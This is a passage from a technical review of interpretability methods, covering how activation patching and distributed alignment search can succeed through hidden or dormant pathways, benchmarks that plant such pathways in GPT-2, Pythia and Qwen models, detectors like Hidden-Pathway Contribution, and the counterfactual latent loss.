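Grant and colleagues conclude that the patch crosses the decision boundary only by activating this silent unit. This is true in the first case but not in the second, where $u_1$ produces the answer as it does for a natural member of class A. They also argue that projecting the patched activation onto the region between the natural class-A activations confirms this, because the answer then returns to class B. But the projection has the same effect in the second case, which doesn't involve $u_3$. Both patched activations project to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of class A, which has a score of 0. So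 a projection can remove a patch's effect even when there is no hidden pathway.

In another example from the same paper, every unit involved is active on natural inputs. The output is

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4,$$

and $h_1$ always equals $h_2$, so the two cancel and the network's answer depends on the average of $h_3$ and $h_4$. The base activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and the source activation (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. If we patch only $h_2$, the activation becomes (1, 3, 1, 1) and the output is −1, exactly the source output. A researcher could conclude that $h_2$ carries the decision, although the patch never touched $h_3$ or $h_4$.

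Grant and colleagues think such balanced pairs are unlikely in practice because they require weights in precise proportion. Their reasoning is reasonable for pairs of neurons, but pairs of directions can cancel without such tuning, as the two diagonals in the three-unit network do.

### Changes that the test inputs don't reveal

In the second kind of harmful case, the patch gives the expected answer on every test input but changes how the network would behave in some contexts that the tests don't cover. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. A context here is the other information that later layers combine with the patched activation, such as another part of the prompt.

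We can extend the network above to show how this happens. Suppose that a later layer also receives a number $c$ from the context, between 0 and 1, and gives a third answer, C, whenever

$$u_3 + c > 1.$$

On natural inputs, $u_3$ is 0, so the network never answers C. In the first patched case, $u_3$ is 0.5. If every test prompt has $c = 0$, the sum is 0.5 and the network answers A, as the researcher expects. In a context with $c = 0.8$, the sum is 1.3 and the network answers C.

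Testing more pairs of prompts wouldn't reveal this if they all had $c = 0$. The researcher would have to vary the context, and a language model has too many possible contexts to test them all. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in different contexts and reporting any divergence outside the null space. For the same reason, a change may seem to belong to the behavioural null space only because the experiment omitted the contexts in which it affects behaviour.

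### The same divergence under different claims

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. In a conference talk on the paper, Grant and colleagues contrasted finding "a computational pathway that does X" with finding "the computational pathway that does X". The first patched case above supports only the weaker claim, because activating $u_3$ produces class A, but the network identifies natural members of class A through $u_1$ and $u_2$.

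The level of detail matters too. They give the example

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding $v$ to an activation leaves the output of $W$ unchanged, because $1 - 1 = 0$ and $2 - 2 = 0$. The change therefore doesn't affect a claim about what the matrix computes as a whole. But none of the four individual products is 0, so the contribution of each weight does change.

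For this reason, Grant and colleagues think there can be no complete list of harmless divergences independent of a claim. We could always revise the claim to permit a divergence it had excluded. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) avoids the problem by choosing one claim, that the model's own mechanism uses the patched representation. An intervention counts against this claim if the resulting answer depends on later computation that doesn't occur in natural runs with the same output. This seems the right standard for most of the experiments discussed so far, since they were meant to find out how a model normally works.

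### Disconnected and dormant directions as a form of divergence

The disconnected-dormant mechanism combines harmless and harmful divergence in one patch. Moving an activation along a disconnected direction has no effect on the output, however unusual the resulting activation is. The harm comes from moving it along the dormant direction. Natural activations barely vary along this direction, so any substantial variation there is divergent by definition, as Grant and colleagues note. In the three-unit network, for example, the patch along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ caused such variation by setting $h_2$ to 1.

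Hidden pathways can also arise without a disconnected direction. In the disconnected-dormant mechanism, that direction picks up a difference between the prompts. Mean-difference patching in the four-coordinate network doesn't need such a direction, because it adds the same vector to every activation. A split test designed for the disconnected-dormant mechanism would therefore fail to detect some kinds of harmful divergence.

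Still, the concept of hidden pathways doesn't settle the dispute over $v_{\text{MLP}}$. Its definition includes directions as well as units, so it also covers the supposedly genuine patch on $h_3$ in the three-unit network, which activates a direction that is 0 on every natural input. To treat this patch differently from the one along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, we again need a reason to prefer certain units or component boundaries. Such a distinction is somewhat easier to justify in a nonlinear network, because a ReLU unit has a definite threshold, and whether an input crosses it doesn't depend on our choice of basis.

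### Self-repair

Hidden pathways resemble self-repair, in which other components compensate when a researcher removes one. In GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, for example, backup heads can perform part of the Name Movers' function when those heads are removed. In both cases, components that normally have little effect become important after an intervention.

Self-repair usually reduces the measured effect of an intervention, whereas a hidden pathway of the kind described here creates an effect. Suppose a head contributes 3 to the logit difference, and removing it causes a backup head to contribute 2 instead of 0. The logit difference then falls by only 1, and the researcher underestimates the head's contribution. If we hold the backup head at its original value, the logit difference falls by 3. With a hidden pathway, holding later components within their natural range makes the patch's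 effect smaller, because the effect depended on activity outside that range.

The source of the ability also differs. A backup head is part of the trained network and responds to information in the prompt, such as the names. The direction $v_{\text{MLP}}$ does not require its MLP layer to be trained, because DAS found an equally effective direction in an MLP with random weights.

The boundary between backup heads and hidden pathways isn't sharp. A backup head that is completely inactive until another head fails would meet the definition of a hidden pathway in that context, and an ablation can itself push activations off the natural distribution. Here too, the strength of the evidence depends on the claim. The backup head is good evidence that the network can complete the task without its main heads, but poor evidence of how the network completes it when those heads are working.

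### How often successful patches rely on unnatural activity

Liu and Chen looked for hidden pathways in unmodified versions of GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. They intervened on the residual stream in tasks such as subject–verb agreement and choosing between "he" and "she". When an intervention produced the intended answer, they checked whether that answer depended on neurons in later layers having activations outside their normal range for prompts with that answer.

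In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. This is reassuring about ordinary patches, and the result also held in a harder test, which trained DAS while excluding the directions most likely to contain the genuine signal, so any success had to come from elsewhere. In Pythia-6.9B, the search still succeeded 2,232 times with only one principal component excluded, and none of those successes depended on neurons outside their normal range.

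In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, about 30% of the restricted search's successes on subject–verb agreement at the last token depended on unnatural activity in later layers. The paper calls these cases candidates because nobody knows the model's true mechanism well enough to confirm them. The search was designed to avoid the genuine signal, so the 30% figure doesn't estimate how often this happens when DAS is used normally.

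The low rates are consistent with the result for $v_{\text{MLP}}$. That direction lies in the hidden activations of an MLP layer, while these interventions were in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had also found a direction there that looked genuine. Patching $v_{\text{MLP}}$ also rarely changes the answer, so most of its effect would not appear in a count of successes. And a patch can produce an unnatural combination of activations, such as those for Paris together with those for Italy, while every neuron stays within its usual range.

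## Detecting successes that come through hidden pathways

The output of a successful patch doesn't show whether the answer came through the network's normal computation or through a hidden pathway. To test a method for telling these cases apart, we would need patches whose pathway we already know, and an ordinary network doesn't provide any. Grant and colleagues list the lack of a principled way to classify harmful divergence as one of the gaps in their work.

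The distance between a patched activation and natural ones grows with harmless and harmful changes alike, so it isn't a reliable way to distinguish them. In the three-unit network, the natural states lie on the line $(x, 0, x)$. Setting $h_1$ to 100 in the state $(1, 0, 1)$ moves it 70 units from this line but leaves the output the same. Setting $h_2$ to 1 instead moves it only 1 unit from the line but changes the output from 1 to 3.

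The software library *reward-lens* combines distance with effect size. It computes the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each direction relative to how much natural activations vary along it:

$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}.$$

Here $a$ is the patched activation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the natural ones. The library flags a patch if $D$ exceeds 2, and labels it pernicious if its effect is also at least a tenth of the original difference between the two runs. This rule can't separate genuine successes from misleading ones, because both have large effects. The threshold of 2 also seems too low. The average of $D^2$ over natural activations equals the number of dimensions, so in 768 dimensions a typical natural activation has a $D$ of about 28.

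### Planting pathways in language models

In a September 2026 preprint, Liu and Chen make up for the lack of known cases by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behave as before unless someone intervenes. Rerunning each intervention with the pathways switched off shows how much of its effect depends on them.

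One task is subject–verb agreement, where the model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". The other is a gender task, where it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The benchmark includes only pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly with an absolute logit difference greater than 1.

Each pathway unit reads the input of an MLP layer at the last token, two or four layers after the patched one. It computes

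$$a(x) = \text{ReLU}(u \cdot \tilde{x} - b), \qquad b = \max_{x' \in \mathcal{D}} u \cdot \tilde{x}' + \delta,$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the layer's normalised input on prompt $x$, $u$ is a direction of length 1 and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of benchmark prompts. The margin $\delta$ is between 0.05 and 0.8 standard deviations of the natural values along $u$.

In a made-up example, the benchmark prompts reach at most 2.0 along $u$, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and $\delta$ is 0.2. The unit's threshold is then 2.2, so it outputs 0 on every benchmark prompt. If a patch pushes the layer's input to 2.7 along $u$, the input exceeds the threshold by one standard deviation. On most benchmark prompts, this is enough to move the logit difference by about 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20.

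Each modified model contains 24 such units. Half read directions along which the layer's input varies a lot, so a patch can activate them by moving too far along an ordinary direction. The other half read directions with very little natural variation, like the dormant directions of Makelov and colleagues. Half of the 24 units push the output towards one of the two answers. If the direction such a unit reads already correlates with an answer, the unit pushes towards that answer. The remaining units push the output in a random direction.

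The pathways come in four families, which differ in where the units send their output:

- **Silent** pathways are new units that write directly to the residual stream.
- **Hijack** pathways feed into one existing MLP neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- **Distributed** pathways spread the same input over 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range** pathways spread it over 128 existing neurons and keep each neuron within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unnatural. Their signal is ten times stronger before this limit applies, to make up for what the limit removes.

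In the first three families, at least one unit takes a value it never takes on natural prompts. We call these pathways unit-visible.

Liu and Chen call an intervention pathway-dominated if the pathways supply more than half of the final logit difference. They call it a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the intended answer and the answer flips when the pathways are off. For example, if the logit difference is 3 with the pathways and 1 without them, the intervention is pathway-dominated, but the model would give the same answer without the pathways. If the difference is 3 with them and −1 without them, the intervention is also a wrong-mechanism success.

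### The interventions

The benchmark contains 1,405,500 interventions on the residual stream, at the subject's token or the last token. Some replace the whole activation, and others add a multiple of the difference between class averages, up to five times. The rest use directions from DAS:

- DAS trained on the original model, with the patch scaled by a factor between 0.2 and 4.
- The same direction mixed with a random natural one, up to 85 degrees away.
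- DAS trained on the model with planted pathways.
- Restricted DAS, also trained with the pathways present, which has to avoid both the direction found in the original model and the leading principal components (the directions along which activations at the site vary most). It usually excludes 32 components.

Restricted DAS is the harder test mentioned earlier, which shows how easily a search can succeed without the genuine signal.

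### Detectors that examine the patched activation

Three of the detectors measure distance at the patched site. The first measures the distance to the nearest natural activation. The second is a version of the Mahalanobis distance, computed in 200 principal components with a separate term for whatever lies outside them. The third, Grant and colleagues' local-PCA distance, fits a flat surface to a neighbourhood of natural activations and measures how far the patched activation lies from that surface.

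The local-PCA distance ignores movement along the surface, so it can be small even when a patch goes much too far in an ordinary direction. Half of the planted units respond to this kind of overshoot.

Grant and colleagues also propose a test of whether a divergence affects behaviour, which they call Algorithm 1:

1. Find the natural activations of the intended class that are closest to the patched one, and fit a flat surface to them.
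2. Project the patched activation onto this surface. The part that the projection removes is the divergence vector $v$.
3. Add $v$ to a range of natural activations and run the rest of the network on each.
4. If the output changes by more than a chosen tolerance for any of them, classify the divergence as harmful. Otherwise, classify it as harmless.

They warn that the algorithm only approximates harmlessness and is least reliable when a change has an effect in some contexts but not others. The algorithm also assumes that a divergence is harmless only if it does not affect behaviour.

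This assumption can cause a misclassification in the paper's own four-coordinate network. The first mean-difference patch worked through the silent unit $u_3$, and the second worked through $u_1$, as natural members of class A do. For the first patch, $v = (0, 0, 0, -0.5)$, and adding it to the four natural activations changes the score by up to 0.5. For the second, $v = (0, 0, 0, 0.5)$, and the score changes by up to 0.25. With a strict tolerance, Algorithm 1 therefore classifies both as harmful, although only the first relies on a hidden pathway.

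### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen propose a detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), that measures how much of the answer's margin disappears when neurons after the patch have to stay within their usual ranges.

First, they record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last token, separately for natural prompts with each answer. The range runs from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile. After an intervention, they note which answer the model gives and run it again with every one of these neurons limited to its range for that answer. They apply the limits layer by layer, so later layers receive inputs that already reflect the earlier limits. Writing $\text{LD}$ for the logit difference after the intervention and $\text{LD}_{\text{lim}}$ for its value with the limits in place, the score is

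$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{sign}(\text{LD})\,(\text{LD} - \text{LD}_{\text{lim}})\big)}{\text{median}_{x \in \mathcal{D}}\,|\text{LD}(x)|}.$$

The numerator is the margin lost, or zero if the limits make the answer more certain. The denominator is the typical margin on natural prompts, so a score of 1 means the loss equals that typical margin.

For example, suppose that the typical margin is 4, and that a patch makes the model answer "she" with a logit difference of 5. One later neuron is between 0 and 1 on natural prompts with this answer, and each unit of its activation adds 2 to the logit difference. If the patch raises the neuron to 4, the limit brings it back to 1. The logit difference then falls by 6, to −1, so the model goes back to "he" and HPC is 6/4 = 1.5. If another patch gives the same logit difference while this neuron is at 0.8 and all others are within their ranges,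 the limits change nothing and HPC is 0.

HPC also distinguishes the two patches in the four-coordinate network. On natural members of class A, $u_3$ is always 0, so the limit removes the first patch's entire score. In the second patch, $u_1$ is 0.25, which is within its natural range, so that patch's score stays the same.

HPC has four versions. The one just described, with ranges for all neurons, is HPC-L. A stricter version, HPC-S, limits only neurons that are active in fewer than 1% of natural runs with the same answer. The other two can detect unnatural combinations of activations. HPC-PCA first projects each layer's activation onto the main directions of variation in natural runs with that answer, and HPC-Loc projects it onto a surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural activations.

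To see why a projection might help, suppose two neurons always have equal values between 0 and 1, and the output depends on the first minus the second. A patch that sets them to 1 and 0 keeps both within their ranges, so HPC-L does not detect it. Projecting onto the line where the two are equal gives 0.5 and 0.5, so the difference becomes zero and the patch's effect disappears.

### How well the detectors work

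Liu and Chen compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rank positive cases below negative ones.

The first test used a small synthetic network with ten classes, an extension of the one from Grant and colleagues. At thresholds that caught 90% of the harmful cases, the three distance measures also flagged between 93% and nearly 100% of harmless changes in the null space, while Algorithm 1 flagged 4% and HPC flagged none. Among successful interventions, Algorithm 1 had an AUROC of 0.87 and HPC had 0.94.

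For the language models, the main question was which successes came from the wrong mechanism. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the four models and two tasks. "Later distance" is a comparison method that measures how unusual the later MLP activations are but doesn't test whether they affect the answer.

| Detector | Unit-visible pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| nearest neighbour | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
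| local PCA | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Algorithm 1 | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| later distance | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| HPC-S | 0.51–1.00 | 0.48–0.58 |
| HPC-L | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC-PCA | 0.82–1.00 | 0.55–0.92 |
| HPC-Loc | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the gender task, the nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances have scores between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and pathway family, so successes that came through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Treating closeness as the sign of a planted pathway wouldn't work either, because the order is reversed on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-6.9B, where the scores are 0.54 to 0.62.

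These distances look much better if we include unsuccessful interventions and try to identify the pathway-dominated ones. For silent pathways in GPT-2's gender task, the nearest-neighbour distance has an AUROC of 0.74 on this test, compared with 0.38 for identifying wrong-mechanism successes. The 0.38 matters more because researchers draw conclusions from successes.

The difference between the later distance and HPC-L shows why testing causes is useful. In Pythia-6.9B's gender task, for instance, the later distance reaches only 0.57 to 0.63 on unit-visible pathways, while HPC-L reaches 0.82 to 0.87. Unusual activity in later layers is common among successes, and much of it has little to do with the answer.

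HPC-S works on silent pathways but is often close to chance on hijack and distributed ones, because these use neurons that are also active on natural prompts. One safeguard that Grant and colleagues suggest, checking whether an intervention changes which ReLU units are active, has a similar problem. It would catch $u_3$ in their network but could miss an unusually high activation in a neuron that natural prompts also activate.

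The in-range family is the hardest. In GPT-2 small, HPC-L reaches 0.94 on agreement but only 0.54 on gender. In the three larger models, it scores 0.39–0.70. HPC-Loc raises this to 0.73–0.85 in both Pythia models and to 0.85 on agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. It still scores only 0.48 on gender in Qwen2.5-7B, where no detector is reliably better than chance. The 0.48 estimate is rough because only 6 of the 24 configurations had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score.

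Some of the other figures are less stable than they look in the table. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and the AUROC of HPC-L fell from 0.86 to 0.76. Pooling all GPT-2 gender interventions instead of averaging over configurations gives HPC-L an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.77 on unit-visible pathways. HPC still does better than the distance measures, but its lead in GPT-2 is smaller than it looks from the averages.

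### DAS finds the planted pathways

DAS uses the planted pathways when they make the right answer easy to reach. The table covers the three unit-visible families. The first two columns show the share of DAS's successes that were pathway-dominated, and the last two cover restricted DAS on the gender task.

| Model | DAS, gender | DAS, agreement | Restricted DAS, success rate | Restricted DAS, pathway-dominated share |
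|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% | 12–26% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 16–20% | 76–89% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 14–18% | 92–98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | 8–10% | almost 100% |

On the gender task, DAS mostly didn't use the model's own mechanism, although it could have. On the agreement task, where the natural signal is strong, DAS rarely used hidden pathways in GPT-2 small but used them more often in the larger models. The training objective doesn't favour the model's own mechanism over a hidden pathway, so we can't tell from high interchange accuracy which one DAS used. On GPT-2, penalising unnatural later activity made DAS return to the model's own computation in most cases.

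DAS can activate the pathways even if they were absent during its training. Directions from the original Pythia models still produced pathway-dominated successes on the gender task when the patch was scaled by a random factor of up to 4. These made up 39 to 63% of all successes with unit-visible pathways. Some of them were due to overshoot, which an ordinary patch with a factor of 1 would avoid.

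Restricted DAS succeeded less often, but on gender most of its successes were pathway-dominated. In Qwen2.5-7B, these successes came from only 6 or 7 of the 24 configurations. On agreement, restricted DAS succeeded in 16 to 24% of cases in the Pythia models, but only 20 to 51% of these successes were pathway-dominated. This is likely because the natural signal for agreement extends beyond the 32 excluded components, so restricted DAS could still use part of it.

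DAS made less use of in-range pathways. On gender, they dominated 6 to 25% of its successes, depending on the model, and restricted DAS almost never succeeded. This is somewhat reassuring because HPC detects these pathways worst. But they still dominated 38% of DAS's successes on agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, so we can't assume that a search will avoid them.

### Looking for hidden pathways in unmodified models

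For the unmodified models, Liu and Chen counted the successes with an HPC-L above 1, which means the limits removed more than a typical natural margin. They added the name-completion task for all models except Pythia-1.4B.

The maximum of 0.8% given earlier for ordinary interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models was calculated with this measure. It came from DAS on the gender task in GPT-2, and the share in Qwen2.5-7B was zero. No whole-activation patch exceeded the threshold in any model. The Qwen result on gender is based on only 1,053 successes, because patching the subject's token rarely changes that model's answer.

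The results for restricted DAS depend on the model and on how many principal components it has to avoid. For subject–verb agreement, they were:

| Components excluded | Pythia-6.9B, successes | of which HPC-L > 1 | Qwen2.5-7B, successes | of which HPC-L > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 841 | 0 | 154 | 49 (32%) |
| 4 | 479 | 0 | 155 | 47 (30%) |
| 32 | 218 | 0 | 55 | 2 (4%) |

In Pythia-6.9B, DAS could still change the answer in about a third of cases with one component excluded. None of these successes relied on out-of-range neurons, so the simplest explanation is that the genuine signal occupies more than a few directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect of a distributed representation. Success after excluding the main directions is therefore not by itself a sign of a hidden pathway.

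In Qwen2.5-7B, all of the suspicious cases were at the last token in layer 20. Only 2 of the 808 successes from ordinary DAS there were suspicious. In the gender task, 10 of the 71 successes with one component excluded were suspicious, and the name-completion task had no suspicious cases.

None of the suspicious cases exceeded 1 under HPC-S, so they involved neurons that are active on natural prompts and that the patch pushed outside their ranges, rather than neurons that are normally silent. The drop from 30% to 4% on agreement also suggests that these patches went too far along directions that natural activations use. If the search had been using directions with little natural variation, excluding more of the leading components should have made little difference. However, only 55 successes were left with 32 components excluded.

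About two thirds of the suspicious cases also exceeded 1 under HPC-PCA, and about half did under HPC-Loc. Measured by local-PCA distance, the suspicious cases were 2.5 to 7 times as far from natural activations as whole-activation patches at the same site. This distance comparison is weak evidence, because a whole-activation patch inserts an activation the model produced naturally, so its distance is bound to be small.

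Liu and Chen give two reasons to treat these cases only as candidates: the ground truth is missing, and later layers can react to the limits themselves, much as backup heads react to the removal of a Name Mover. This reaction can make the answer look more dependent on out-of-range activity than it is. In a small comparison, Qwen2.5-1.5B had no candidates among 591 successes and its instruction-tuned version had one among 599, but neither model received its prompts in chat format.

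### What the check can miss

To find out how informative the low rates are, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to successes known to come from the wrong mechanism in the models with planted pathways. HPC-L was above 1 for 80 to 94% of the successes that used unit-visible pathways, but for at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways.

If many ordinary successes came through unit-visible hidden pathways, the check would almost certainly have found them. We can conclude very little about in-range pathways, because the check detects only 2.6% of the successes that come through them. Even if 31% of all successes came through in-range pathways, the check would flag only 0.8% of all successes.

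HPC also limits only MLP neurons, and only at the last token. A patch that changes where later heads attend can therefore avoid these limits if the neurons stay within their ranges. At the sites where patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of DAS's effect to changes in attention. Across all sites, holding only the last token's attention fixed removed 43% of DAS's excess effect over whole-activation patching. They also point out that a patch along one direction never moves the activation further than the full difference between the two prompts. Such a patch can therefore activate a pathway through attention without making the activation unusually large.

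The result for Qwen2.5-7B doesn't contradict those for attention. The two methods define a suspicious effect differently, so a low rate on one doesn't imply a low rate on the other. HPC checks for later neurons with unnatural values in a run that produced the intended answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz's comparison checks for an effect that the whole activation doesn't have, even one far too small to change the answer.

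HPC would probably also miss $v_{\text{MLP}}$ in GPT-2 small, even if that patch were strong enough to flip the answer. The unnatural step happens inside the patched layer, where $W_{out}$ turns movement along a dormant direction into a signal in the residual stream, but HPC limits only the layers after it. Those layers receive a signal similar to the one the S-Inhibition heads write when the names come in the other order, so their neurons should stay within their natural ranges.

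HPC also has smaller gaps. In the two largest models, it covered only every second MLP layer. The natural ranges came from the same templates as the interventions, whereas separate text would have given a more independent standard. HPC also needs natural prompts with the same answer as the patched run, which makes it harder to apply to open-ended text.

### How closely planted pathways resemble natural ones

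The planted pathways show what a detector can find, but they don't measure how often similar pathways occur in natural networks. Their design also favours HPC in three of the four families. For silent pathways, the natural range of each added unit is just 0, so limiting it to that range is nearly the same as switching the pathway off, which is how the benchmark defines the correct label. A high score in that family therefore shows little more than that the code works. Liu and Chen acknowledge this and treat the in-range family as the informative one.

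The pathways are also unusually easy to activate. Their thresholds lie just above the highest natural value, and going one standard deviation past the threshold is usually enough to change an answer. There is no reason to expect dormant directions in a natural network to be this easy to activate. The shares for DAS on the gender task are therefore better evidence of what DAS does when a strong shortcut exists than of how often it takes one in practice.

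In other respects, natural pathways may be harder to detect. The direction that links $v_{\text{MLP}}$ to the output has no threshold, and an MLP with random weights contains a similar direction. The benchmark also has no pathways that run through attention. Good performance on the benchmark is thus a reasonable minimum requirement for a detector, and failure on it is more informative than success. The failure of the distance measures is the clearest result, because they couldn't identify even pathways deliberately made easy to trigger.

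### An order for the available tests

No single test covers every kind of misleading success, but they complement each other fairly well. A researcher who has found a subspace with DAS could apply them in this order:

1. **Patch the whole activation at the same site.** This reporting check from Tanyel and Ayvaz comes first because it is cheap and includes a run with attention fixed, which covers the route that HPC leaves out. If the whole activation has no effect, the later tests can't turn the subspace's success into evidence about the site.
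2. **Apply the split test if a matrix with a large null space follows the site.** This is the case for the hidden activations of an MLP layer, where HPC is likely to miss a disconnected-dormant pair.
3. **Run HPC-L and HPC-Loc on the successful patches.** A score above 1 on either is a reason to inspect the patch before drawing conclusions from it. A low HPC-L rules out only reliance on out-of-range neurons, and a low HPC-Loc adds some evidence against unnatural combinations.
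4. **Plant pathways in the model under study.** The share of them that HPC finds varies a lot between models and tasks, so a rate measured on GPT-2 may not apply. Without this control, we can't tell a network without hidden pathways from a detector that doesn't see them.
5. **Repeat the patch in other contexts.** Grant and colleagues recommend this to catch dormant behavioural changes. It comes last because there is no natural point at which to stop.

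Distance from natural activations is still worth reporting because it shows how unusual an intervention is, but using it to filter successes could do harm. On the gender task, keeping only the patches closest to natural activations would have discarded mostly genuine successes and kept a larger share of the misleading ones.

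## Keeping interventions close to natural representations

Tests after training can expose some misleading patches, but they miss others. Researchers can also make such patches less likely from the start by choosing a better place to patch or by changing what the patch has to achieve.

### Patching at a bottleneck

The easiest remedy is to choose a better site for the intervention. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for subspaces at activation bottlenecks, especially in the residual stream, and checking more than the subspace's effect on the output. At a given token, every signal from earlier components must pass through the residual stream, whereas the S-Inhibition heads' signal bypassed the layer 8 MLP.

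DAS also has fewer directions to exploit in the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the stream after layer 8 has no equivalent of the MLP's null space, so the strict form of the disconnected-dormant mechanism can't occur there.

A weaker form of the problem can still occur, because a direction only has to be irrelevant to the one output the researcher measures. This is why learned directions often have excess effects even at the readout.

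Tanyel and Ayvaz cite an extreme example from Konrad and colleagues, in which a linear classifier can detect the moral framing of a text from a language model's activations. That information lies almost at right angles to the direction that determines the model's verdicts, and the framing has no measurable effect on them. Patching the whole readout would therefore do almost nothing, but the first-order theory predicts that patching a single direction could still shift the verdict.

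The residual stream at one token is also a bottleneck only for that token. A complete bottleneck requires either the readout or every position in a layer. Patching an incomplete bottleneck can overshoot even without a trained direction. In Pythia-410m, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the whole activations at the adjective and the verb of short movie reviews. The patch produced 120.3% of the total effect in layer 14 and 121.7% in layer 15, so mixing activations from the original and source runs moved the answer further than the source prompt itself did.

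A bottleneck stops a signal from bypassing the patch, but it doesn't restrict which direction DAS finds. The case for $v_{\text{resid}}$ depends at least as much on the circuit analysis as on where the vector is located.

### The counterfactual latent loss

Ordinary DAS specifies only the output that a patch should produce. The counterfactual latent (CL) loss, which Satchel Grant introduced in *Model Alignment Search* (2025), also specifies what the patched activation should look like. Grant and colleagues build the target as follows:

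1. Use the hypothesised program to work out what value each variable should have after the patch.
2. Find natural inputs for which the program's variables have exactly these values.
3. Average the network's activations on those inputs.

Suppose the program has one variable for the landmark's city and another for the language of the prompt. If the patch sets the city to Paris in an English prompt, the target is the average activation over English prompts about landmarks in Paris. With $m$ such prompts $x_i$, it is

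$$h_{CL} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h^{(x_i)}.$$

The loss for a patched activation $\hat{h}$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL}(\hat{h}, h_{CL}) = \frac{1}{2}\,\|\hat{h} - h_{CL}\|^2 - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat{h} \cdot h_{CL}}{\|\hat{h}\|\,\|h_{CL}\|}.$$

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Training minimises a weighted sum of this loss and the DAS loss,

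$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{CL} + \mathcal{L}_{DAS},$$

where a larger $\epsilon$ puts more weight on staying close to natural activations.

Grant and colleagues added the loss to the Boundless DAS experiment on price judgements, which uses a model with 7 billion parameters. The dataset rarely contained a prompt with the required combination of values, so they generated one for each patch. For small values of $\epsilon$, the earth mover's distance between patched and natural activations fell, while interchange accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. They plot both measures as curves but don't list the values.

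So DAS had been producing more divergence than it needed to reach its accuracy. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra divergence had activated hidden pathways, or whether the CL loss removed any. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways without ruling them out.

The method needs natural inputs for every combination of values that a patch can create. A patch that combines Paris with Italy has no target, because no natural input has that combination.

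The average of several natural activations may also be a poor target. If natural activations lie on a circle, their average is the centre, which is not on the circle. In the four-coordinate network with the silent unit $u_3$, the average activation of class A has a score of 0, so a patch that matched this target exactly would give the wrong answer. The Boundless DAS experiment avoided this problem because each target came from a single prompt.

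An average also can't capture how coordinates vary together. In the simulated grid of ten classes, the natural activation (1.1, 0.1) and the unusual patched one (1.1, −0.1) are equally far from their class centre, (1, 0), and at the same angle to it. The CL loss is therefore the same for both.

### Restricting the loss to causal dimensions

A target for the whole activation also constrains parts of it that the hypothesis doesn't mention. Grant and colleagues therefore devised a version that compares only the learned subspaces. Let $\hat{h}^{(i)}$ and $h_{CL}^{(i)}$ be the parts of the patched activation and of the target that belong to variable $i$. The loss is then

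$$\mathcal{L}'_{CL} = \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{CL}\big(\hat{h}^{(i)}, h_{CL}^{(i)}\big).$$

Training treats $h_{CL}^{(i)}$ as fixed at each step, so gradient descent can't lower the loss by moving the target. They used this loss alone, without the DAS loss, so training never used the network's output. By Tanyel and Ayvaz's reasoning, such an objective doesn't reward an inflated effect.

They tested it on the simulated grid, with 16 coordinates of random noise added to the two that determine the class. The paper gives these two coordinates variances of 0.01 and a covariance of 0.2, which is mathematically impossible, so the exact shape of the classes is unclear. They trained a small network to classify the points, then trained the subspaces on eight of the ten classes and tested them on a set that included the other two.

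The DAS loss gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the two relevant coordinates and an interchange accuracy of 0.997. The CL loss gave a distance of 0.007 and an accuracy of 0.9988. This distance comparison is slightly biased towards the CL loss, because the DAS solution was selected for the highest accuracy and the CL solution for the smallest distance.

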